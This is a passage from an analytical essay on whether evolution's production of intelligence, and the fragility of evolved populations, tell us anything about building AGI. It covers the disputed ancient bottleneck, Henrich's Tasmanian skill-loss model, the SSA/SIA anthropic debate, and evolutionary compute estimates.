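But very different histories can produce nearly the same counts. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) found a history with only a mild decline that produces almost the same counts as the supposed crash. When they gave FitCoal the counts from the mild history, it wrongly produced a sharp crash. Two other programs, which use more of the information in each genome, roughly recovered the mild history. Deng and colleagues concluded that the crash was probably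 a statistical artefact.

They also pointed out that Hu and colleagues had found the crash in African populations but not in others. People outside Africa separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both groups. In a separate analysis, Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a history without the crash fits the data better.

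The FitCoal team replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to build their mild history. The team tested both programs against ten billion simulations and found FitCoal much more accurate. Only FitCoal detected the crash in simulated data that contained one. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

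The reply weakens criticisms that rely on mushi. But a program that detects real crashes may also report false ones, and IFLScience notes that other established methods do not find this crash either. Fossils don't clearly support the crash. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* says that hominin fossils from many parts of the world suggest any effects were limited.

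The assumption of a single population, in which anybody could mate with anybody, may also be wrong. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) found that two ancestral populations explain modern genomes better than one. These populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. The population that contributed more to our ancestry went through a severe bottleneck soon after the separation, hundreds of thousands of years before the crash that Hu and colleagues propose.

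Human ancestors may therefore have come close to extinction, even if this particular crash never happened. The news agency AFP asked outside scientists about the original claim, and they doubted its precision but did not deny that a near-extinction was possible (Taipei Times, 2023).

Even a confirmed crash would be ambiguous evidence of fragility. A population of 1,280 breeding individuals would have been vulnerable to disease and drought, yet it would have lasted for 117,000 years, or nearly 5,000 generations. We cannot count its survival as strong evidence of toughness, because if it had died out we would not be here to study it. These hominins also lived long before *Homo sapiens*, so we could learn little from their fate about how well modern humans cope with danger.

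### Is general intelligence good for survival?

Klotz argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good long-term survival strategy. He judges strategies by how long lineages last, because a measure such as technology would favour humans from the start. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have survived without general intelligence for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Cyanobacteria, a group of photosynthetic microbes, have done so for at least 2.7 billion years.

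He also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. About 76% of species died out after an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. As mammals spread into places the dinosaurs had left empty, their brains grew larger.

Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence. *Homo sapiens* took about 290,000 years to develop farming and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. The knowledge that helps people cure diseases can also help them make new ones. He therefore thinks the danger comes from the ability itself and would remain even if everybody had good intentions.

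An obvious objection is that our species has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and has spread to every continent. Klotz accepts these figures but regards them as evidence only of short-term success. His own sources suggest that this spread could also help humans survive in the long term. Wide geographic range is the most consistent predictor of which groups survive mass extinctions, and humans have an exceptionally wide range and a varied diet. Intelligence gave them both, though it did not make them small or quick to breed.

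His comparison with horseshoe crabs is also uneven, because he sets one young species against a whole group of species, none of which has lasted 450 million years. Many unintelligent lineages have vanished, and Klotz acknowledges the related problem that the ancient lineages we can see are the ones that happened to survive.

Intelligence may not be the only trait that endangers the organisms that have it. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. Some geologists think the oxygen also destroyed methane that had kept the planet warm, and so helped cause a global ice age. The cyanobacteria survived, but they could not foresee the danger or do anything about it.

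People can sometimes guard against extinction. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Klotz calls the prospect of preventing extinction the most compelling objection to his argument, but replies that intelligent species may create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

Humanity's long survival suggests that the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) calculated that if this risk were one in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result, but they found that the bias was unlikely to matter much.

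Our record of surviving our own inventions is far shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1% chance of causing extinction every year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of lasting this long, so our survival does not show that the risk is small. The existence of nuclear weapons also does not show that intelligent species usually destroy themselves. Klotz is right that the long-term value of intelligence is unproven, but he has much less evidence for the stronger possibility he raises, that intelligence hurts a species' chances of survival more than it helps them.

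### How a population forgets

A population can lose valuable skills without any change in its members' brains. People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the islanders then lost some of their more complex technology because too few people were learning from one another.

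Archaeologists at Rocky Cape, in northern Tasmania, have found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago. By about 4,000 years ago the ratio was one to 15, and by 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools at all. The Tasmanians also seem to have stopped making warm, fitted clothing, perhaps because they had sewn it with bone tools. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland side of Bass Strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

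Henrich models the process by giving each person a skill score. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than the person they copied, because they misunderstand or forget something, but a lucky mistake or experiment occasionally makes somebody better. The next generation then copies the best of these learners. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ε + ln *N*)

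Here α is the copying loss, or how far a typical learner falls short of the expert. β measures the spread of the learners' results, *N* is the number of learners, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The formula includes ln *N*, the natural logarithm of *N*, because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. The skill improves if the gain from having many learners exceeds the copying loss, and decays otherwise.

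Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) puts Tasmania's 18th-century population at about 4,000. If all 4,000 people learn a difficult skill with an α of 10 and a β of 1, average skill changes by −10 + 0.6 + 8.3, or about −1.1 per generation, since ln 4,000 is about 8.3. In a connected population of 100,000, it changes by −10 + 0.6 + 11.5, or about +2.1. An easier skill, with an α of 5, improves in both populations.

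| Learners | Easier skill (α = 5) | Difficult skill (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.9 | −1.1 |
| 100,000 | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| Number needed to avoid decline | about 83 | about 12,400 |

The values of α and β are invented, but they show how an isolated group could keep improving its simple stone tools while its more complex ones got worse. They also show that teaching matters as much as population size. Cutting the population from 100,000 to 4,000 reduces each result by 3.2, so a teaching method that lowered α by 3.2 would offset the loss of 96% of the learners.

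A better-documented case comes from north-west Greenland, where an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks and bows. They did without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. The Polar Inuit plainly still had the intelligence to make kayaks during those years, but they had nobody to show them how.

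### Did isolation really cause the losses in Tasmania?

Some of the Tasmanian evidence is uncertain. Fish bones disappear from the island's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and many archaeologists infer that people stopped fishing. Henrich reports that the older bones may instead have come from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. He replies that his argument does not depend on fishing, because the loss of bone tools and other technologies still needs explaining. People may also have stopped sewing heavy clothes because the climate had warmed since the ice age.

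*The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) disputes the wider claim that population size drives technological change. Collard and other researchers had earlier compared hunter-gatherer groups and found that the risk of food shortages predicted the complexity of their tools better than population size did. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) found that, among ten island societies in Oceania, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. The number of people sharing ideas is easier to count on islands than in mainland groups, which trade and marry with their neighbours, but ten societies is a small sample.

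The model depends on everyone being able to recognise and copy the best expert in the population. If children learn only from their parents, the ln *N* term disappears, and a larger population has no advantage. Real learning probably falls somewhere in between. Nobody has measured α and β for bone tools either, so whether the model produces a decline depends on values that its supporters and critics are free to choose.

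Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested Henrich's idea that skills can decay when fewer people learn them. They used a computer game in which groups of 2 to 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. Larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. This supports Henrich's idea, though an experiment cannot show that skills decayed this way in Tasmania.

Writing has since made much knowledge less dependent on living experts. But modern technology still depends on many skills that no book fully explains and that few people have, even in a large population.

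### What children have to be given

A newborn has a human brain but knows no language, arithmetic or trade. Deaf people in Nicaragua provide clear evidence of how much other people contribute. Before the late 1970s, most of them grew up apart from one another and used gestures they had made up with their families. When new schools brought deaf children together, the children created a sign language, and younger pupils who joined later made its grammar more complex. Children evidently have a strong innate capacity for language, but they need a community in which to use it.

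Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined that community. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four adults who had jobs and handled money but had grown up without words or signs for counting. They could not reliably match the number of objects in groups larger than three, even though they lived among people who could count.

Children also need attentive care from adults. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) followed 136 young children from orphanages in Bucharest, whom they had randomly assigned either to foster families or to stay in institutions. At four and a half, the children assigned to foster families had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay. Local children who had always lived with their own families averaged about 109. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two orphanage groups is good evidence that care affects mental development.

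Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of over 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Mathematics and reading depend even more directly on teaching.

Children's dependence on others makes human intelligence vulnerable, but it seldom causes a whole population to lose that intelligence. Nearly all children learn a language without formal lessons. More advanced abilities are easier to lose because each generation has to spend years learning them again.

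### What carries over to machines?

Most causes of biological fragility do not apply to AI models. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, which engineers can copy exactly, check for errors and store in several countries. Raising another mathematician takes more than 20 years, while starting another copy of a model with the same mathematical ability requires a file transfer and suitable computers. Models can still perform unreliably, but copying does not make them worse.

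In Henrich's model, exact copying makes both α and β zero. Skill then does not decline, however few copies exist, but it does not improve either, because improvements come from the lucky errors and experiments of imperfect learners. To improve an AI system, developers have to train it further or change its design.

Stored files can survive but become unreadable. In 1986, the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by publishing a new survey on laser discs. By the early 2000s, hardly anybody had a working machine to read them, although the original book was still legible. Specialists had to recreate the old computer system in software. An AI model could become unusable in the same way if its owners kept the file but lost the programs and hardware needed to run it.

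A running model also needs electricity, cooling, repairs and specialised chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they rely on suppliers in many countries. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which a person can get from wild food. If a war destroyed the world's power stations and chip factories but left scattered survivors, human intelligence would outlast the machines. Stored models might work again centuries later, but only if somebody rebuilt suitable computers and the files were still readable.

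Identical copies of an AI model can also fail together, because a flaw in one is present in all of them. People vary, so a disease that kills most of them may spare some who are resistant. Developers can reduce the risk of AI copies failing together by keeping different models and older versions.

Fragility in organisms is therefore weak evidence about machines. Hunger, slow reproduction, imperfect learning and long childhoods do not threaten a stored model, and we can learn little from the history of life about how long chip factories and power grids will last. Klotz's argument about self-made dangers could still apply to machines, because it concerns what an intelligent agent can do to its surroundings, whatever the agent is made of. He acknowledges that biological and artificial intelligence are not perfectly comparable, but argues that those who want to build AGI should have to show that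 it can avoid the same dangers.

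## If evolution produced intelligence, does it follow that engineers can?

Scott Alexander argues that engineers should outpace evolution because they can plan. Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he claimed that if something has evolved, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly hard.

Moravec reasoned that the number of ways to combine parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody can find a complicated design by trying every combination. Evolution worked in stages instead, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. If a device has 30 parts and each part comes in two forms, there are about a billion possible devices (2³⁰). A designer who can divide the device into six units of five parts and test each unit separately needs at most 192 trials (6 × 2⁵). Moravec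 thought that human designers use the same method as evolution but work faster, partly because they can predict some results without a trial.

He thought the main obstacle was that computers were about a million times too slow. He believed engineers could close this gap in ten years and perhaps reach human equivalence in the 1980s, which did not happen.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made a more cautious version of the argument. He reasoned that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can probably produce human-level AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He would have been surprised to see it by 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100. He set aside disasters and deliberate decisions not to build such machines, since these would not show that people lacked the ability.

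Chalmers acknowledged that evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, to produce intelligence. He still thought the argument from evolution was good enough that sceptics had to answer it.

### Where the argument could fail

Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from problem difficulty, and break it into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
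2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was "non-hard" for evolution to do so.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

"Non-hard" means evolution needs no extraordinary luck, so intelligence develops on most planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, about evolution's luck, and premise 3, about engineers' ability.

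The history of life provides no evidence of how good engineers are, so premise 3 needs support from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The argument is most useful to people who think engineers are good but doubt they could solve problems that hard.

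Premise 2 is subject to an observation selection effect, like a lottery winner's estimate of the odds based on their own win. Every civilisation will find that its own planet produced intelligence, whether the odds were one in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth, but an engineer can't conclude from this alone that they are about equally difficult, because the two cases may not be equally good evidence. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar here is evidence about how easily it evolves. If one theory implies that sonar exists on every planet like ours and another that it exists on 1% of them, finding it on Earth favours the first by 100 to one. Finding intelligence on Earth does not similarly favour the theory that it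 evolves easily, unless our own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers dispute.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the rules and then learns that her room is among the first ten. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

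Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were randomly selected from all actual observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. Before she learns her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, while if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Being in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times more probable under heads, so learning that she is in one raises her probability for heads from 1/2 to 100/101, or about 99%.

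Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Before she learns her room number, she should think tails 100 times more likely than heads. Her room number then favours heads by 100 to one. The two effects cancel, so her probability for heads is 1/2.

| Probability of heads | Before she learns her room | After she learns it is one of the first ten |
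|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

One reason to accept SIA comes from betting. If God repeated the experiment many times, there would be ten people in the first ten rooms after every toss, so about half the people in those rooms would be there after heads. If they all bet on heads at odds of 100 to one, as SSA recommends, they would lose heavily as a group.

Shulman also describes a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. A listener whose phone rings should think tails about 100 times as likely as heads. Hardly anybody would dispute this, because the listener existed before the toss and might not have received a call. Under SIA, existing at all counts as receiving the call. Its critics can reply that God had no directory of possible people to choose from.

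SSA has a different weakness, because its answer depends on the reference class and philosophers have no agreed way to choose one. The answer of 100/101 assumes that the woman's reference class includes people in rooms 11 to 1,000. If it includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten, SSA also gives 1/2.

### What the two rules imply about evolution

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved.

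However, a theory also has to allow for at least one observer. The observable universe has roughly 10²² to 10²⁴ stars. If the chance of intelligence on each living planet were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a universe of that size would almost certainly contain no intelligent life. SSA therefore counts against a probability that low unless the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe. Cosmologists take that possibility seriously, so the probability could still be that low.

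Under SIA, by contrast, our existence is extremely strong evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. We multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in a position like ours that there would be if it were true. If one living planet in ten produces such observers, there are 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many of them as there would be if one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ did. Almost no other evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom imagine evidence that makes it a trillion trillion times more probable that intelligence is hard to evolve than that it is easy. Someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not hard.

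SIA seems to favour a middle level of difficulty, at which intelligence appears fairly reliably but typically takes several billion years. It does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers who see what we see, and we see a planet where intelligence took more than four billion years to appear. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, fewer planets would have a history like ours.

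We also see no aliens. SIA favours explanations that still allow many civilisations like ours, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible or civilisations destroying themselves before they spread. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA can make such explanations the most probable even if their prior probability is only 0.1%.

They add that advanced civilisations might simulate people with experiences like ours, and these simulated people might greatly outnumber people on real planets. SIA would then favour theories on which civilisations use most of the universe's resources for simulations. A few civilisations per galaxy might be enough for that, so intelligence could be much rarer than one case per solar system, though still nowhere near as rare as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

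Many philosophers reject SIA because it settles factual questions with almost no evidence. Bostrom imagines physicists preparing an experiment to decide between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. If someone gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes that universe certain. Some defenders accept these conclusions.

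If these conclusions are unacceptable, the case for premise 2 must rest on the separate evolution of clever animals and the limit on recent hard steps. Both are evidence against some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the evidence gives premise 2 mixed and perhaps moderate support.

Clever animals may be weak evidence about how hard human-level intelligence is to reach. Crows evolved their intelligence separately from humans, but enlarging a crow's brain might not produce general intelligence. Chess programs have this limit. They beat every human at chess, but nobody can turn one into a general intelligence by enlarging it.

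### Which luck would engineers have to repeat?

Even if evolution did need extraordinary luck, engineers might not. It depends on where the luck came.

| Possible stroke of luck | Would engineers need to repeat it? |
|---|---|
| A planet with a mild climate and few giant impacts | No |
| The origin of life, or of complex cells | No, because computers already exist and run on electricity |
| The first neurons | Probably not, though simple models of neurons may leave out something important |
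| A brain design that becomes much more capable as it grows | Yes, unless a different design also works |
| The change between apes and humans | Partly, because machines can learn from what people have already written |

Most of the proposed hard steps are near the top of the table. Carter could therefore be right that intelligent life is extremely rare, and engineers could still find intelligence fairly easy to build. For example, if the improbable event was one cell swallowing another nearly two billion years ago, programmers would not need to repeat it.

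Luck in the design of the brain would be a serious problem, and the evidence might not reveal it. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case that the timing argument would not rule out. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on nearly every planet with animals, but that only one early design in a trillion can be extended to human-level intelligence. Whichever design appears first takes over permanently, so most planets are stuck with a poor one. On the lucky planets, evolution continues at an ordinary pace, so observers there would see no suspiciously long wait.

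Clever animals would not reveal this luck either if it came before their lineages split from ours.

Engineers would still be better off than evolution in this case. They can abandon a design that has stopped improving, whereas a lineage of animals cannot start again with different neurons. And if the human brain does contain a one-in-a-trillion design, engineers have more than eight billion working examples to study. Understanding how a brain works may be very hard, but it doesn't require finding the design by chance.

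### What engineers can do that evolution can't

Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. If most animals in a species die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Selection also acts on many traits that have nothing to do with thinking, such as defences against parasites. Engineers can reward intelligence directly and set tests that become harder in small steps.

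Engineers can also copy a better design from elsewhere. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres leave from the back, so the eye has no blind spot. Vertebrates have kept their arrangement for hundreds of millions of years because they cannot borrow the octopus's design and because any gradual rewiring would have to work at every stage. A camera designer who noticed the problem could fix it in the next model.

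Evolution may be unable to produce some inventions at all. Shulman's examples of things that were hard for evolution but easier for people include fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, made a similar point in reply to Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He wrote that not every possible design can evolve, so the fact that animals use networks of neurons is no argument that machines should. Even if McCarthy was right, the example of animals turned out to be a useful hint, since today's leading AI systems use artificial neural networks.

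Evolution has advantages too. It has had enormous populations and billions of years, and it tests every design in the real world at no expense. Some things that evolve easily may therefore be difficult to engineer. C4 photosynthesis, a more efficient way for plants to capture carbon dioxide in hot climates, has evolved separately more than 60 times, so it clearly evolves easily. An international project has been trying to build it into rice since 2008 and has not yet produced a crop that farmers can grow.

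Engineers have done better where they did not have to copy photosynthesis. A typical solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, while most crops store only about 1% as plant matter. But solar panels do not produce food. How hard it is for engineers to replace photosynthesis depends on which of its results they need, and the same is true of intelligence.

### Do machines need something that only evolution provides?

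The philosopher Oisin Deery (2020) argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that we cannot currently build machines that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are. On Deery's account, an evolved species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are the proper standard for measuring it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems in this way, so their designers would have to supply an equivalent, either by writing it into the system explicitly or by replicating the process that produced it in animals. Deery thinks nobody knows how to do either.

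Deery may be right about that, but the evolutionary argument could still hold, because a machine could do everything that AGI requires without being intelligent in the way an animal is. To refute it, he would need to show that a system that never had to survive could not do some of those tasks.

AI developers also shape their systems more than Deery's contrast suggests. They adjust a system repeatedly to improve its results and keep the versions that work best. Hendrycks has argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and give them drives for self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, are not convinced, and point out that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. If so, Deery cannot settle the matter just by observing that machines did not evolve. He would have to say which feature of natural selection is missing and why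 it is necessary.

Language models are a problem for Deery's view. Their basic training is to predict the next piece of text, which has little to do with survival, yet they acquired a wide range of abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, says in an interview published by the Poggio Lab that he "absolutely did not expect" this method to produce general intelligence. He believes it has, though many researchers disagree. Even if those researchers are right, the models' abilities are much broader than one would expect from Deery's argument. A defender of Deery could answer that the models borrowed the results of evolution, since the people who wrote the text had evolved, but engineers are free to use those results.

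### Arguments from the brain's complexity

Others doubt that engineers can produce intelligence, because the brain is so complicated. Nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025), referring to artificial neural networks. Brains contain many kinds of neuron, use many chemical signals and can reassign regions after an injury. They probably don't learn by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, which works backwards from an error to adjust each connection.

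The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), accepts these differences but thinks they provide almost no evidence that powerful AI is far away. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a human brain could match its abilities. Human brains would still be complicated, because a brain ten times as large that worked in the same way would nearly triple a person's food needs at rest and make birth even more dangerous. Natural selection would therefore favor packing the same ability into a smaller, more intricate organ, whether or not a simple design was possible.

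Kokotajlo makes a similar point about instincts. A capable brain with no built-in preferences might pursue something other than having children. Much of the brain's complexity may exist to direct its abilities towards reproduction, and engineers could leave that part out. If this is right, it also weakens Deery's case, because the shaping that machines lack may affect what animals want more than what they can work out.

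The brain's low energy use is a poor objection for the same reason. A single advanced AI chip uses hundreds of watts, far more than a whole brain. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) questions whether this is the right comparison and looks at efficiency per token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. But a machine could waste a lot of energy and still be intelligent, if someone were willing to pay for the electricity.

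### How good is the comparison with aeroplanes?

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. In the 1890s, people still didn't understand many things about birds, including how they soared without flapping and kept their balance. Evolution had taken an immense number of generations to produce them. A sceptic could have cited all of this, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903.

He suggests that the decisive factor in powered flight was how much power an engine could deliver for its weight. With a research assistant, he collected figures for historical engines and found that powered flight arrived around the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He argues that engine progress explains why flight arrived in that decade, and that the Wrights were the first to achieve it because of their skill. More power also makes design easier, since a very strong engine can lift a clumsy aircraft.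 He expects larger networks and longer training to make AI design easier in the same way.

A good argument from complexity would therefore have to show that powerful AI needs something AI now lacks, and that engineers won't discover it soon after their systems are large enough. Kokotajlo thinks the best candidate for this missing ability is learning from few examples. A machine that needs far more experience than a person might never learn to run a company, because the world would change before it had seen enough cases. If making networks larger does not solve this, engineers will need a new idea. He calls this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight control would take decades to solve.

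The history of engines is more complicated than his graph. In late 1903, the astronomer Samuel Langley twice launched an aircraft whose engine weighed about as much as the Wrights' but was about four times as powerful. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Power was clearly not enough, although the fact that two teams were so close to success in the same month supports Kokotajlo's view of timing.

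Using engines as a model for computers has a deeper problem. Aircraft designers knew which forces they had to balance from George Cayley's work almost a century earlier, so they could explain why a stronger engine would help. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence. They have found that larger networks trained for longer usually do better, but they don't know how large a network has to be to match a person. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined.

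An aeroplane also does only part of what a bird does. It carries people across oceans, but it cannot land on a branch, find its own food or repair a wing. Airlines do not need it to do those things. Kokotajlo's conclusion does not require AI to do everything people do either, because it concerns "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world on an enormous scale. Such AI could be worse than people at some things. AGI has to match people at nearly everything, so the comparison with flight supports the case for AGI less well.

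Flight is also an example that people remember because engineers succeeded. To judge how often engineers match evolution, we would need a list of attempts, including cases like C4 rice, that someone drew up without knowing the results. Kokotajlo says he would like to see such a study and calls flight only weak evidence for his view of AI. His reply to the argument from complexity is stronger than his positive case because it doesn't depend on flight being typical.

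### How far should an undecided reader move?

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the parts of intelligence engineers would have to reproduce were not hard to evolve. She gives engineers a 70% chance of building AGI this century if those parts were not hard to evolve, and a 30% chance if they were hard. Her overall probability of AGI this century is then 50%.

If she uses SSA, she learns nothing from her own existence, but she can still use the evidence from clever animals and the timing of evolution. Shulman says this evidence is not extreme and the answer still depends on one's initial probabilities. If the evidence is three times as probable on the non-hard view as on the hard view, her probability for the non-hard view rises from 50% to 75%. Her probability of AGI becomes 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%.

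If she uses SIA, she becomes practically certain that intelligence was not hard to evolve, but her probability of AGI rises only to 70%, because SIA doesn't bear on whether engineers can build intelligence even if it evolved easily.

These numbers are invented. A reader who saw a closer link between evolution's difficulties and engineers' would change their estimate more. With a weaker link, such as chances of 60% and 40% instead of 70% and 30%, a reader would reach only 55% under SSA. A modest rise in confidence seems about right for someone who does not accept SIA. The argument should have a larger effect on people who suspect that no physical process could produce intelligence, since evolution did it with ordinary matter.

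The fact that evolution produced intelligence should have much less effect on estimates of when engineers will succeed than on whether they can. Moravec and Chalmers both started from this fact, but Moravec hoped for human-level machines in the 1980s, while Chalmers allowed centuries. When Moravec wrote in 1978, forecasters had little other evidence. They now have decades of results from AI research, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters rely mainly on surveys of experts, prediction markets, and trends in computing power and machine performance.

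## How much computation would it take to reproduce human intelligence?

Moravec based his early dates on an estimate of how much computing power human-level machines would need. Forecasters have refined this method, but they still disagree enormously about the amount required. Some count only the computation one human brain does while a person grows up, and others count the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons.

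Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Running a finished AI system requires a certain speed. Training, which gives the system its abilities, requires a certain total number of operations, and engineers can do them quickly on many chips or slowly on a few.

### Running evolution again

The most literal way to reproduce human intelligence would be to simulate natural selection, with artificial creatures that mutate and compete until some are as intelligent as people. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do this in a year. They left out the evolution that came before nervous systems, because engineers would not have to repeat it.

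Shulman and Bostrom's estimate starts with insects, of which about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, the world would contain 10²⁴ insect neurons. The figure of 100,000 is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. They multiply the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect this total, since all human brains together had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons before farming.

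To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. If simulating one neuron at its natural speed takes *c* FLOP/s, the computer needs

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × *c* = 10³⁴ × *c* FLOP/s

The result therefore depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron (*c*) | Speed of the computer (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, with many neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
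| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical signals | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Several separate parts for each neuron | roughly 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, they would need a model that used one operation per neuron every thousand seconds, which is far less computation than any model they mention uses.

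When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century of growth at that rate would bring the supercomputer to about 10³¹ FLOP/s. That is the bottom of their stated range, but only a thousandth of what the inputs imply. They concluded that a century of progress would not be enough, and the corrected figure strengthens that conclusion.

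Engineers could save a lot of computation by avoiding evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that are always lethal, and it tests an animal's fitness over a whole lifetime when a short test might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

The estimate leaves out the computation programmers would need to simulate a physically realistic world like the one in which animals evolved. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates of this kind may therefore not be an upper bound. The total could also be higher if human-level intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Shulman and Bostrom's calculation covers one planet's history, so if only one planet in a million with animals produced human-level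 intelligence, engineers who copied evolution should expect to need about a million times as much computation.

### How fast is a brain?

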